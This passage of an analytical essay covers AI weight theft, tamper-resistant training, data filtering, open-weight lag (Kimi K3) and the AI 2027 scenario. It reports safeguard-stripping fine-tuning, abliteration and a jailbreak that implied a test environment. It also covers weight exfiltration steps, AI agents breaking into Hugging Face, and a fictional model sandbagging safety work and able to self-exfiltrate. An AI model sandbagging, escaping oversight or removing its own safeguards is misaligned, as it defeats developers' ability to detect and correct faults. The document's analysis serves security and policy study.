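Researchers tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The unprotected model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. After the attacks, models with older safeguards were back above 60%, while the TAR model averaged 35.2%, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing. TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was less successful at protecting refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared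 with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some attacks unlike those simulated in training. In December 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, re-examined TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise. Repeating the attacks with different random starting values, or changing routine details of the set-up, was enough to overturn the original conclusions. Qi and colleagues warned against relying on such methods in their current state, though they did not reject the goal of durable safeguards.

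Two studies from 2026 suggest that the warning still applies. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective settings each time. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, since a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost much of its ability is little use to a criminal. After tampering, every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

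The TAR version of Llama 3 did somewhat better than the unprotected one, with a worst score 0.12 lower. But before any attack, it scored about 18% on the test of general ability, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Developers are unlikely to accept that much loss of ability for such a small improvement.

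Tamper-resistant training did help against much weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack and tuned the defence to it, one method cut a model's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such training might therefore protect against users who accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, but someone who has stolen a frontier model is unlikely to stop after a weak attack.

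Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Few Steps Further* why this kind of defence is so difficult. The developer has to finish its defence before the weights get out, while the attacker can study the result and train for as long as needed. All fifteen defences they surveyed, including TAR, assume limits on the attacker that nothing enforces. They tested six of the fifteen on four models, and in all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. In most cases the defence only delayed the attacker, although one defence kept one model's harmfulness low throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities.

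When a model leaks, the value of this training depends on how long it delays a thief. *Open Technical Problems* estimates that even thousands of steps of tampering may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, which would be a negligible obstacle for a thief who has spent months breaking into a developer.

Newer work is closer to the aim of *Deep Ignorance*. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a developer can stop a released model from later learning a chosen ability, instead of only making it refuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, describes safeguards inside the model as promising but "early-stage and technically demanding". On the evidence so far, a developer should not count on tamper-resistant training to limit the damage from a theft.

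### Facts are easier to leave out than skills

*Deep Ignorance* studied a danger that is unusually well suited to filtering training data. Making a pathogen more infectious requires precise facts that appear in a small share of all documents, and a model can write emails or explain tax law without them.

Filtering training data is less effective at controlling a model's general behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text, and that it may need examples of bad behaviour in its training data to learn to avoid it.

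Hacking is even harder to filter out, because much of it is ordinary programming. To find or repair a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the code does and where it could go wrong. A developer could remove published attack tools and descriptions of break-ins from the training data, but a model that had learned to program well might still work out attacks for itself. Removing the programming data too would make the product much less useful. *Open Technical Problems* treats it as an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity.

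Anthropic's models suggest that the two are closely linked, since its everyday model, Claude Opus 5.5, found slightly more software vulnerabilities than the restricted Mythos 5.1. Hosted filters struggle with the same overlap. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude models, but CBS News reports that the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted exploit. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. While a hosted filter can examine each request, a developer filtering training data has to decide what to remove months earlier, without knowing who will use the model or why.

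TAR's results on cybersecurity may be a counterexample, but they don't show whether the protected model was still competent with computers in general. After tampering, that model answered 28.6% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 46.4% for the unprotected model, and it lost only 7.5 points on other subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues left subjects related to cybersecurity out of that second score. Answering multiple-choice questions about security is also very different from breaking into a system.

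### The version for trusted users

Even where filtering works, some people have good reasons to want the knowledge it removes. Vaccine researchers, for example, need to know about dangerous viruses. A developer that wants to help them has to keep a second version of the model with that knowledge, and a leak of that version would do as much harm as if the developer had never filtered anything.

Having two sets of weights still reduces the risk. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards, so every machine that serves the public also holds the restricted model's weights. If the public version were instead a separate model trained on filtered data, those machines would hold only its weights. Suppose a developer needs ten sites to serve the public and one to serve its vetted biologists. Each site independently has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year. If all eleven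 sites hold the full version, the chance that it leaks that year is about 10.5%. If only the biologists' site holds it, the chance is 1%. The advantage shrinks as the trusted group grows and needs more machines.

Training two large models from scratch would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to train the filtered model first, then copy it and teach the copy the missing biology. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this would take a lot of good material, but the developer would have plenty because its filter had already collected it. That material would also be worth stealing, since a thief would need it to teach the filtered model the same biology. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to publish the material their own filter removed.

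They also suggest that the developer could avoid a second model by hosting only the filtered version and letting trusted users connect it to a restricted library of dangerous biology. The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use any information it is given, but here the developer would use that ability to control access. Someone who stole only the weights would not get the library.

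The library would need its own protection, and it would be much easier to steal. At an egress limit of one megabyte a second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days, but copying out a one-gigabyte library would take about 17 minutes. It is also unclear whether a model without training in biology but with a good library would be as useful to a biologist as a model trained in the subject.

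Neither arrangement would do much to prevent hacking with leaked weights, because a developer can't move general programming skill into a library or confine it to a second model without ruining the first. Any model good enough to sell to programmers would also be worth stealing to use in cyberattacks.

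## Kimi K3 and how much time a staged release buys

If a developer can't train hacking ability out of a model without ruining it, the harm from a leak depends largely on how long attackers would otherwise have waited for a similar model. The strongest objection to the claim that a leak defeats gradual deployment is that the wait would have been short, because other companies soon build comparable models and some publish the weights. On this view, a leak only makes such a model available earlier, as OpenGPT-2 did in 2019. The best evidence for this objection is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

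### An open-weight model close to the frontier

Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July as a hosted model and published the weights on 27 July. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company said it was using the interval to prepare hosting companies and the maintainers of open-source software. It also acknowledged that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a minor problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot advised users to set stricter limits in the system prompt, but since releasing the weights it has had no way to make everyone with a copy do so.

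K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. It is a mixture of experts, which means that it uses only some of its parameters at a time. Each of its 93 layers except one contains 896 small networks called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 104 billion parameters are in use at any moment, or about 4% of the total. This saves a lot of computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different experts and the machine has to keep all of them in memory.

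The licence is less generous than those of Moonshot's earlier models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause requiring businesses that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million over any 12 months. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* adds that a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name, and that companies can use K3 internally without restriction. These terms protect Moonshot's income but would not help it recall the weights.

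Moonshot said K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The table gives some of the results from K3's model card. All are percentages except those for FrontierSWE, which scores models against each other.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench (rebuilding software from scratch) | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 71.9 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
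| FrontierSWE (harder software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| CritPt (physics research problems) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |

Across the card's nine coding tests, K3 scored above Fable 5 on three, above GPT-5.6 Sol on seven and above Claude Opus 4.8 on all nine. Opus 4.8 came out in late May, so about two months later anyone could download a model that was better at programming by these tests. Moonshot ran some of the tests itself and took other scores from public leaderboards. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) offers some outside support, reporting that K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, the part of a program that users see.

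These scores are much weaker evidence about dangerous abilities. Moonshot compared K3 with the public Fable, whose filters pass some requests to Opus 4.8. This happened on 35% of the tasks in one long programming test, and Moonshot acknowledged this may have lowered Fable's score. The only test the card describes as including cybersecurity is Moonshot's own coding benchmark, where Fable fell back to the weaker model on 13 of 80 tasks and refused one more. K3 may therefore be close to the Fable that customers used in July but still well behind Mythos 5, which is Fable without the cyber filters.

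### The distillation dispute

A few days before the weights came out, Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. According to CyberScoop, he said the company had built "a sophisticated internal platform to conduct large scale distillation against U.S. models".

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that its gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. According to Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, researchers thought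 the charge lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

Anthropic has published evidence about Moonshot, though most of it concerns other Claude models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, aimed at coding, tool use and similar skills. In September, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had used 5,380 fake accounts and, in one case, had passed on nearly 300,000 of its own users' requests, mostly to Opus models. Moonshot allegedly gave users Claude's answers under Kimi's name, then trained on them. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and that was a case of distillation.

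The dates also count against the stronger version of the charge. Fable was open to the public for three days in June and then again from 1 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of ordinary access before it announced K3. That was too little time for Fable's answers to shape most of the training of such a large model, but it could have been enough to collect examples for post-training, the later and cheaper phase that refines how a model does particular tasks. Moonshot probably did train on Claude's answers to some extent, but there is little public evidence that Fable is the reason K3 is so capable.

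Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and explained that it can supply only part of what a developer needs to train a model. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train one.

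This dispute matters for leaks because the reply depends on open models arriving soon. If they arrive soon partly because their developers learn from hosted models, the hosts have some control over the delay.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch scores models with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and measures the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. That figure covers a narrower range of abilities but is more relevant to a developer worried about hacking.

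An overall lag can hide a much longer lag in one ability. If open models were three months behind on nine abilities and 13 months behind on a tenth, the average lag would be four months, even though the tenth ability might be the only reason a developer restricted its model. (Epoch's index doesn't average lags this way, but it has the same weakness.) Even within cybersecurity, an open model could match a closed one on routine tasks long before it could find an unknown flaw in a well-tested operating system. An overall lag can also overstate the delay, if an open model is poor at most things but unusually good at the dangerous one.

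Averaging over people causes a related problem. When the company behind a model called Beam assessed the model's biological risk, it used K3 as a public comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a task in which experts scored laboratory protocols written by 20 people, half using Beam and half K3. The K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of ten K3 users and nine of ten Beam users scored zero, and one K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

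With so few participants, this may have been luck or one person's skill. It is weak evidence of how much K3 helps a typical person, since the typical participant scored zero with either model. But for a danger that needs only one capable person, the 56 is more relevant than the average. The test involved no laboratory work, so even that protocol might have failed in practice.

### What a leak costs in months

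In 2025 Toner proposed the adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Reaching an ability first is expensive, but matching it gets cheaper over time, so preventing its spread indefinitely is unrealistic. The delay is still valuable if society uses it to prepare. For hacking, preparing mostly means repairing software. For biology, it could mean better checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

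A leak shortens the buffer, and a simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose a developer plans to restrict access for G months after the first partners get the model. A comparable open-weight model arrives after L months, and the weights leak at month t. Without the leak, attackers would have had to wait until the restriction ended or the open model arrived, whichever was sooner. The leak therefore costs

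min(G, L) − t months,

or nothing if the result is negative.

| Restriction (G) | Open-weight lag (L) | Leak (t) | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 18 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| No end date | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | 6 |

If a developer plans to restrict a model for six months and the weights leak after one, a lag of four months means a loss of three months. A lag of 18 months means a loss of five, because the developer would have ended the restriction at six months anyway. The AI Security Institute's range of four to seven months gives a loss of three to five months.

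G is easy to misread because Anthropic gave the public a model of Mythos's class after nine weeks, but with filters against hacking and no set date for removing them. For an attacker who wanted the hacking ability, only a comparable open model would end the wait. A leak would therefore do more damage to a staged plan with permanent filters than its published timetable suggests, provided that L is long.

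The formula also assumes that people can use the open model's dangerous ability as soon as the model is released. Refusal training probably won't stop them for long. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that "Every open-weight model has an abliterated version", meaning one edited so that it no longer refuses. Mindgard also took a week to bypass the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, using only prompts suggesting that it was in a test environment. The company said the model then produced instructions for bombs and nerve agents. Filtering the open model's training data could make L longer for biology.

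L may be growing for other reasons. The Reuters story, from late November, cites people familiar with the Chinese companies who said that safeguards against distillation had slowed both Moonshot and Z.AI, another leading publisher of open weights. Moonshot had reportedly started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. A US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres also took effect on 19 November. One source expected that if Moonshot lost access to those overseas chips completely, the gap between its major releases would grow from six months to 12 or more, delaying its next model, Kimi K4, to around the middle of 2027.

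In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that measures against distillation slow the smaller updates between major releases, which depend on post-training. He says limits on computing slow the flagship models, which need long, expensive training runs from scratch. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese chips could fill the gap.

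If Moonshot were the only company publishing models at this level, the average wait between a closed model's release and the next Moonshot model would be three months at the current pace, and six months if Moonshot released one model a year. Other companies also publish models, so slowing Moonshot to that pace would actually add less than three months to the wait. Still, the more American developers and officials slow their rivals, the more time a thief gains by stealing a closed model's weights.

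A leak can shorten L. A rival with stolen weights could use the model to train its own, without risking account bans or having to get past filters. Suppose L would have been 18 months and the developer planned to keep its restriction indefinitely. A company steals the weights after one month and publishes its own comparable model at month seven. That company gets the ability 17 months early, and everyone else gets it 11 months early without having access to the stolen weights.

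Leaks before release are worse. If a thief takes the weights two months before the first partners get access, t is −2 and the loss in the example rises from three months to six. Attackers also have two months with the model before any defender outside the company has used it, whereas defenders start first in a normal staged release. OpenAI's research and internal deployment stages both fall in this pre-release period.

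### Can a thief afford to run it?

Another reply is that stolen weights are useless without scarce and expensive machines. K3 gives a fair idea of what is needed, although the largest closed models may be bigger. Toner told the Senate that those models' files probably run to several terabytes. Moonshot stores most of K3 at 4 bits per weight, and Willison gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Just holding it in memory would take 20 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but says this is for efficiency, and the model card lists a single type of Dell server as compatible. *Kimi K3 weights are open* mentions reports of people running the model on clusters of consumer graphics cards, but considers it practical mainly for organisations with serious equipment.

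This is a real obstacle for a lone criminal or a small extremist group. It also limits uses that need the model to run at huge scale, such as individual conversations with millions of fraud victims. It would hardly affect a government, a large company or a well-funded criminal organisation.

It is also less of an obstacle for targeted work. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven companies were offering the model through the service OpenRouter, most at $15 per million tokens of output. At that price, a billion tokens of output would cost $15,000, plus the cost of input. A thief running a stolen model on a few machines would pay more per token, because large hosts spread their costs over many customers. But a group trying to break into one bank could still afford that.

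Public hosting is convenient for small attackers, but offering stolen weights would be riskier for the host. A host offering K3 has Moonshot's permission, or is at least using a public file. A company offering a stolen frontier model would face lawsuits and police attention, though OctoAI's treatment of WizardLM-2 and the continued hosting of Miqu suggest that some hosts would accept the risk for a less notorious file. An attacker could also rent bare machines and run the model without telling their owner.

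Limits on chips do much more to stop a rival from training a model than from running a stolen one, so a state with too few chips to train a frontier model might well have enough to use one. The November rule applies to overseas computing above roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 64 chips Moonshot recommends would stay below that threshold even if each counted as ten H100s.

### Does a stolen model go out of date?

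A stolen file also stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer keeps improving its own model. This reply is quite strong for ordinary business. Customers want the latest model with support and updates, and few would build a product on an illegal copy that falls further behind every few months. Two years after the Miqu model leaked, even the person distributing an enlarged version of it recommended Mistral's newer models.

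It also holds to some extent in computer security. Defenders with a better model can look for the flaws that the stolen one is likely to find and fix them first. This works for companies that install updates quickly, but a hospital with old, unpatched equipment remains exposed to the stolen model however good the newest one is.

The developer's progress doesn't by itself reduce some harms. A model that can help somebody produce a dangerous pathogen can still do so after its developer releases a better one. A vaccine or another defence would reduce the danger, and a newer model might help to develop one, but that could take much longer than a few release cycles.

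Toner pointed out that someone who steals a model can modify it and build on it. A criminal group might fine-tune it for one task or connect it to better tools. A capable laboratory could continue training it and save months of work by using it as the starting point for its next model. The developer's lead over such a laboratory depends on how fast each side improves its model after the theft.

### The argument over open weights

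K3's success intensified a policy dispute. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chair of his council on science and technology, used the model to argue against domestic regulation. In a statement to Axios, he warned of "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the White House was defending open-weight models, and distillation for legitimate purposes, while accusing Moonshot of theft.

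Also in July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories accepted that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks", according to CBS News, but argued that openness makes advanced AI more accessible, lets more people find and fix weaknesses, and strengthens defence. They also argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

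Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign, and responded in a blog post a few days later. According to CBS News, he disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make this harder. That is a fairly modest claim, and someone who accepts it could still think open models have other benefits.

Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The July attack supports the letter's argument about defence. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to decode the attack after Claude's filters had blocked the work, which shows that defenders sometimes need a model no outside company can restrict. But this example doesn't settle whether publishing the strongest models helps defenders more than attackers, because GLM-5.2 was well below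 the frontier on most of the tests in Moonshot's table.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the safety group Concordia AI, takes a position between the two. It supports open weights for defence and research, but recommends that developers set stricter limits on the abilities of models they publish than on those of hosted models, where filters can reduce some of the risk. A company whose business is publishing weights has therefore accepted much of the case for caution with frontier models.

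Even if the letter is entirely right, a theft would seldom bring the benefits it describes. Banks, hospitals and security researchers could download K3 on the same day as criminals, but they would have no lawful copy of a stolen model.

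## The theft in AI 2027 and plans that learn from deployment

Most of the harm considered so far comes from misuse, such as a thief using a stolen model to break into banks or design a pathogen. Gradual deployment is also meant to make the next model safe. Developers hope to use it to catch misalignment, where a model pursues goals they did not intend, but they need time to find and fix the problem. A theft can take away that time by helping a rival catch up, even if the thief never attacks anyone.

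The most detailed account of how this might happen is *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Its five authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on trends in AI, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. The story sets out who does what in each month, so readers can dispute any particular step. This makes it work as an argument, though it isn't evidence that the events will happen.

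### One chance to steal

In the story, an invented company called OpenBrain leads American AI. In mid-2026 its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind, partly because China has only about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China decides to wait for a better model rather than steal the current one, Agent-1, at the risk that the better model will be too well guarded.

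Agent-2 arrives in January 2027. OpenBrain uses it for its own research, and it triples the speed at which the company improves its methods for training and running models. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to outside servers and survive there if it ever tried. OpenBrain cites such dangers as its reason for not releasing the model. Only about 200 employees and 50 officials know its full abilities, but there are several spies in the project.

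In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government, which demands better security, but China steals the weights before that happens. The attackers use an insider's login to take control of about 25 servers that run copies of the model. They extract the encryption keys, use a routine update to intercept the weights, and have each server send out about 4% of the file. The file is about three terabytes, so each piece is roughly 100 gigabytes and takes a couple of minutes to send at just under one gigabyte a second. The whole operation takes less than two hours. A monitoring program detects an unusual transfer and OpenBrain tells the White House, but China already has the weights. With an egress limit of one megabyte a second, copying out the same file would have taken almost five weeks.

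According to the AI Futures Project's notes to the story, OpenBrain keeps some fast connections open after the theft because it retrains Agent-2 every day and its data centres have to send each other the new weights. By May it has closed enough connections that stealing Agent-3, a file of about ten terabytes, would take more than three months, or no more than about 1.3 megabytes a second. This slows research fairly little. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need only about three weeks. The notes also suggest that OpenBrain had not closed these connections earlier because, in early 2026, its security staff mostly could not get approval for measures that might slow research.

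### From six months to two

Within about a month of the theft, the stolen Agent-2 helps Chinese engineers run their mixed, lower-quality chips almost as efficiently as the Americans run theirs. DeepCent also trains the model further and uses it for research, and by August 2027 the company is only two months behind.

Besides the theft, the gap is narrower because China has merged its best researchers and much of its computing power into one project, and because a spy keeps passing on OpenBrain's research secrets until August. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the story by one of its authors, estimates that a month's most important findings might fit in ten kilobytes of text, and that employees could probably reproduce many of them from memory. Outside the story, Anthropic says that Chinese companies' talent, loopholes in chip export controls, and distillation have kept those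 companies close to American ones. A developer can therefore lose much of its lead even if nobody steals its weights.

OpenBrain's two-month lead means that DeepCent is now where OpenBrain was two months ago. In August DeepCent works at about half OpenBrain's pace, so it would need about four months to catch up if OpenBrain paused. With a six-month lead and the same difference in pace, OpenBrain could pause for a year. Both figures are probably too high, since a rival's research speeds up as its models improve. But without Agent-2, DeepCent would also have been slower. The theft shortens the possible pause both by removing most of OpenBrain's lead and by speeding up DeepCent.

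AI 2027 describes Agent-2, the stolen model, as mostly aligned, so the model itself is not the danger here. The theft causes harm later, when OpenBrain has a much more dangerous model and less time to deal with it.

### The vote on Agent-4

In AI 2027, OpenBrain finishes a model called Agent-4 in September. The company's researchers notice that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety problems, as if the model had been deliberately doing that work badly. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, go back to Agent-3, and build a successor that people can understand. Company leaders consider the evidence circumstantial and point out that DeepCent is two months behind. In October the decision goes to a committee of executives and officials, and AI 2027 has a separate ending for each choice.

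In the ending where the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, the AI Futures Project describes how a pause could use up a lead. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate stored versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask them all the same questions. The answers contradict one another, and the team gathers enough evidence to shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

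By December the lead is gone, and the US makes up for it with chips. The President uses emergency powers to take the five trailing American companies out of the race and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. By January OpenBrain has an aligned model, Safer-2.

In the AI Futures Project's other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. By November, DeepCent has fallen three months behind. The Chinese leader fears both American power and misaligned AI, so he offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The race continues, and people lose control of the AI systems.

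This complicates the claim that the theft causes the disaster. When OpenBrain's lead was short, people who wanted to continue argued that stopping was too risky, and when the lead grew, they argued that stopping was unnecessary. A longer lead makes it easier to pause without falling behind, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will choose to pause.

Hacking would make that choice harder. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, another co-author, expects that once AI masters cyberwarfare, governments will worry about Chinese "auto-hackers" getting ahead of their own. If China stole a model that is good at hacking, those governments would have a concrete reason to worry.

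### What the authors changed later

In July 2025, the AI Futures Project added a year and a half to its median forecast for when an AI system would outperform the best human programmers. In November, it said in a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI and that its median estimates had always been somewhat later.

The delay would help prevent theft only if companies used it to strengthen their security. Dean estimates that raising the protection of weights from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months even if the government made it a top priority, so an extra year and a half would be long enough. But in the story, the government makes this effort partly in response to the theft. If it still waited for a theft before acting, the delay would not help.

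AI Futures Project's follow-up story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. DeepCent is more than six months behind and again steals Agent-2. If OpenBrain paused alone, its American rivals would overtake it long before DeepCent could, so the theft matters less to a pause by one company than to a pause by the whole country.

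### What Karnofsky's developer does with its lead

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described the underlying difficulty, which he called the deployment problem. A developer that rushes to use very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, but if it waits, somebody less careful may use such AI first.

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* describes an imaginary company, Magma, that has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Magma also has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. It uses this time to make its own system safe, and it guards the weights so that nobody can get the system without doing the safety work. Once Magma has a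 model that is both powerful and safe, it can work on reducing the danger from everybody else's.

Suppose Magma expects to have 12 months. A thief copies the weights after three months and needs another month to get the model running. Magma then has four months, a third of what it had planned for, before somebody is using an uncorrected version. The thief may not know what is wrong with the model, because it has the weights but not necessarily Magma's test results.

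Plans of this kind also depend on the developer's motives. Redwood Research, a safety research group, later published a plan for another company named Magma, whose only aim is to minimise risk, but real companies also have investors and customers. Karnofsky told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he rejects the common view that every developer wishes it could slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, protecting the weights will preserve an option to slow down that some developers have little wish to use.

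### What fails after a theft

A secret theft by one state and a public release damage such a plan in different ways.

| Part of the plan | After a secret theft by one state | After a public release |
|---|---|---|
| Study the model and retrain it | Still possible, but with less time | Still possible, and outsiders may report faults |
| Make the next model safer | Still possible | Still possible |
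| Pause if tests go badly | The thief can carry on | Anyone with enough chips can carry on |
| Keep others from running an uncorrected version | Fails for one government | Fails for everyone |
| Know how long the lead is | Fails until somebody discovers the theft | The developer knows that rivals have the model |

A state that has stolen a model still has reason to want a model it can control. The developer could send it the test results and a description of the fix despite the theft, because an uncontrollable model could harm people in both countries. The state might suspect a trick to slow it down, which is one reason to publish the evidence so that the state's own researchers can check it.

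In AI 2027, OpenBrain learns of the theft the same morning. If it had not, its leaders would have believed in October that they were well ahead of DeepCent, and the safety team would probably have won the argument for a pause more easily. DeepCent could then have overtaken OpenBrain by surprise.

After a theft, governments can no longer enforce a pause by controlling the weights, but they could still enforce one by controlling chips. The slowdown ending discusses inspectors who confirm that chips are switched off, and sealed devices that report what each chip is doing. Each side would assume the other had a few hidden data centres, but a cluster with 5% of the earlier computing power could do research only about 5% as fast, even with a stolen model. Chip controls would not stop misuse, which takes far fewer chips. In the story, the two governments consider such an agreement in December but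 fail to reach one, mainly for political reasons.

Companies want something similar even without a theft. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, because it might lose ground to less cautious rivals. The companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind all of them at once, and a way to verify that a slowdown was happening.

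### Faults that trial and error misses

All this assumes that a developer with enough time will find the fault. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed that in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He argued that if developers can see what goes wrong and try again, they will probably fix it and people will probably survive. Most of the deadly cases are therefore ones where this process breaks down, and he concluded that safety research should concentrate on them.

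Two such cases were already familiar. A model's abilities might jump so suddenly that the first attempt has to be right, or a model might behave well to deceive its developers. Wentworth added several cases that require neither a sudden jump nor deception.

In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive rewards programmers for reducing error messages on a manager's dashboard. The programmers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have the same problems as before. Wentworth thinks training a model on people's ratings of its answers works in much the same way, removing the faults that raters notice and favouring those they overlook.

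Developers may also not know what to look for. Somebody might ask an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, find that the generator works perfectly, and share the plans online without asking whether people could turn it into a bomb. Leaded petrol passed its early tests because its harm appeared only after decades of large-scale use. Some aims are also hard to measure. In an example Wentworth quotes from another researcher, a campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should.

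People who favour deployment can answer that developers often discover through use what they should have asked. As Wentworth might have predicted, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had partly trained on users' ratings passed its tests, but users noticed within days that the model was flattering them. In 2026 OpenAI's staff likewise noticed behaviour that the company's tests had missed.

These examples are good evidence for faults that show quickly and that users can recognise. They don't help with a fault like leaded petrol's, or with a model that hides what it is doing. The disagreement is partly about which kind of fault will matter most. Counting the faults found so far can't settle that, because the count leaves out hidden ones.

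Wentworth's argument doesn't make leaks less important when faults are slow. It might seem to, because a developer who can't see what is wrong with a model gains little from controlling it.

Governments could eventually ban leaded petrol because its supply depended on refineries continuing to make it. A developer that discovers a slow-developing fault after two years can withdraw a hosted model but not stolen copies, so control of the weights matters most for faults found late. Investigating hidden deception also takes time. The researchers who expose Agent-4 need weeks of questioning and comparison, and a theft that shortens the lead leaves less time for this work, which Wentworth recommends.

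### Rivals in the companies' safety frameworks

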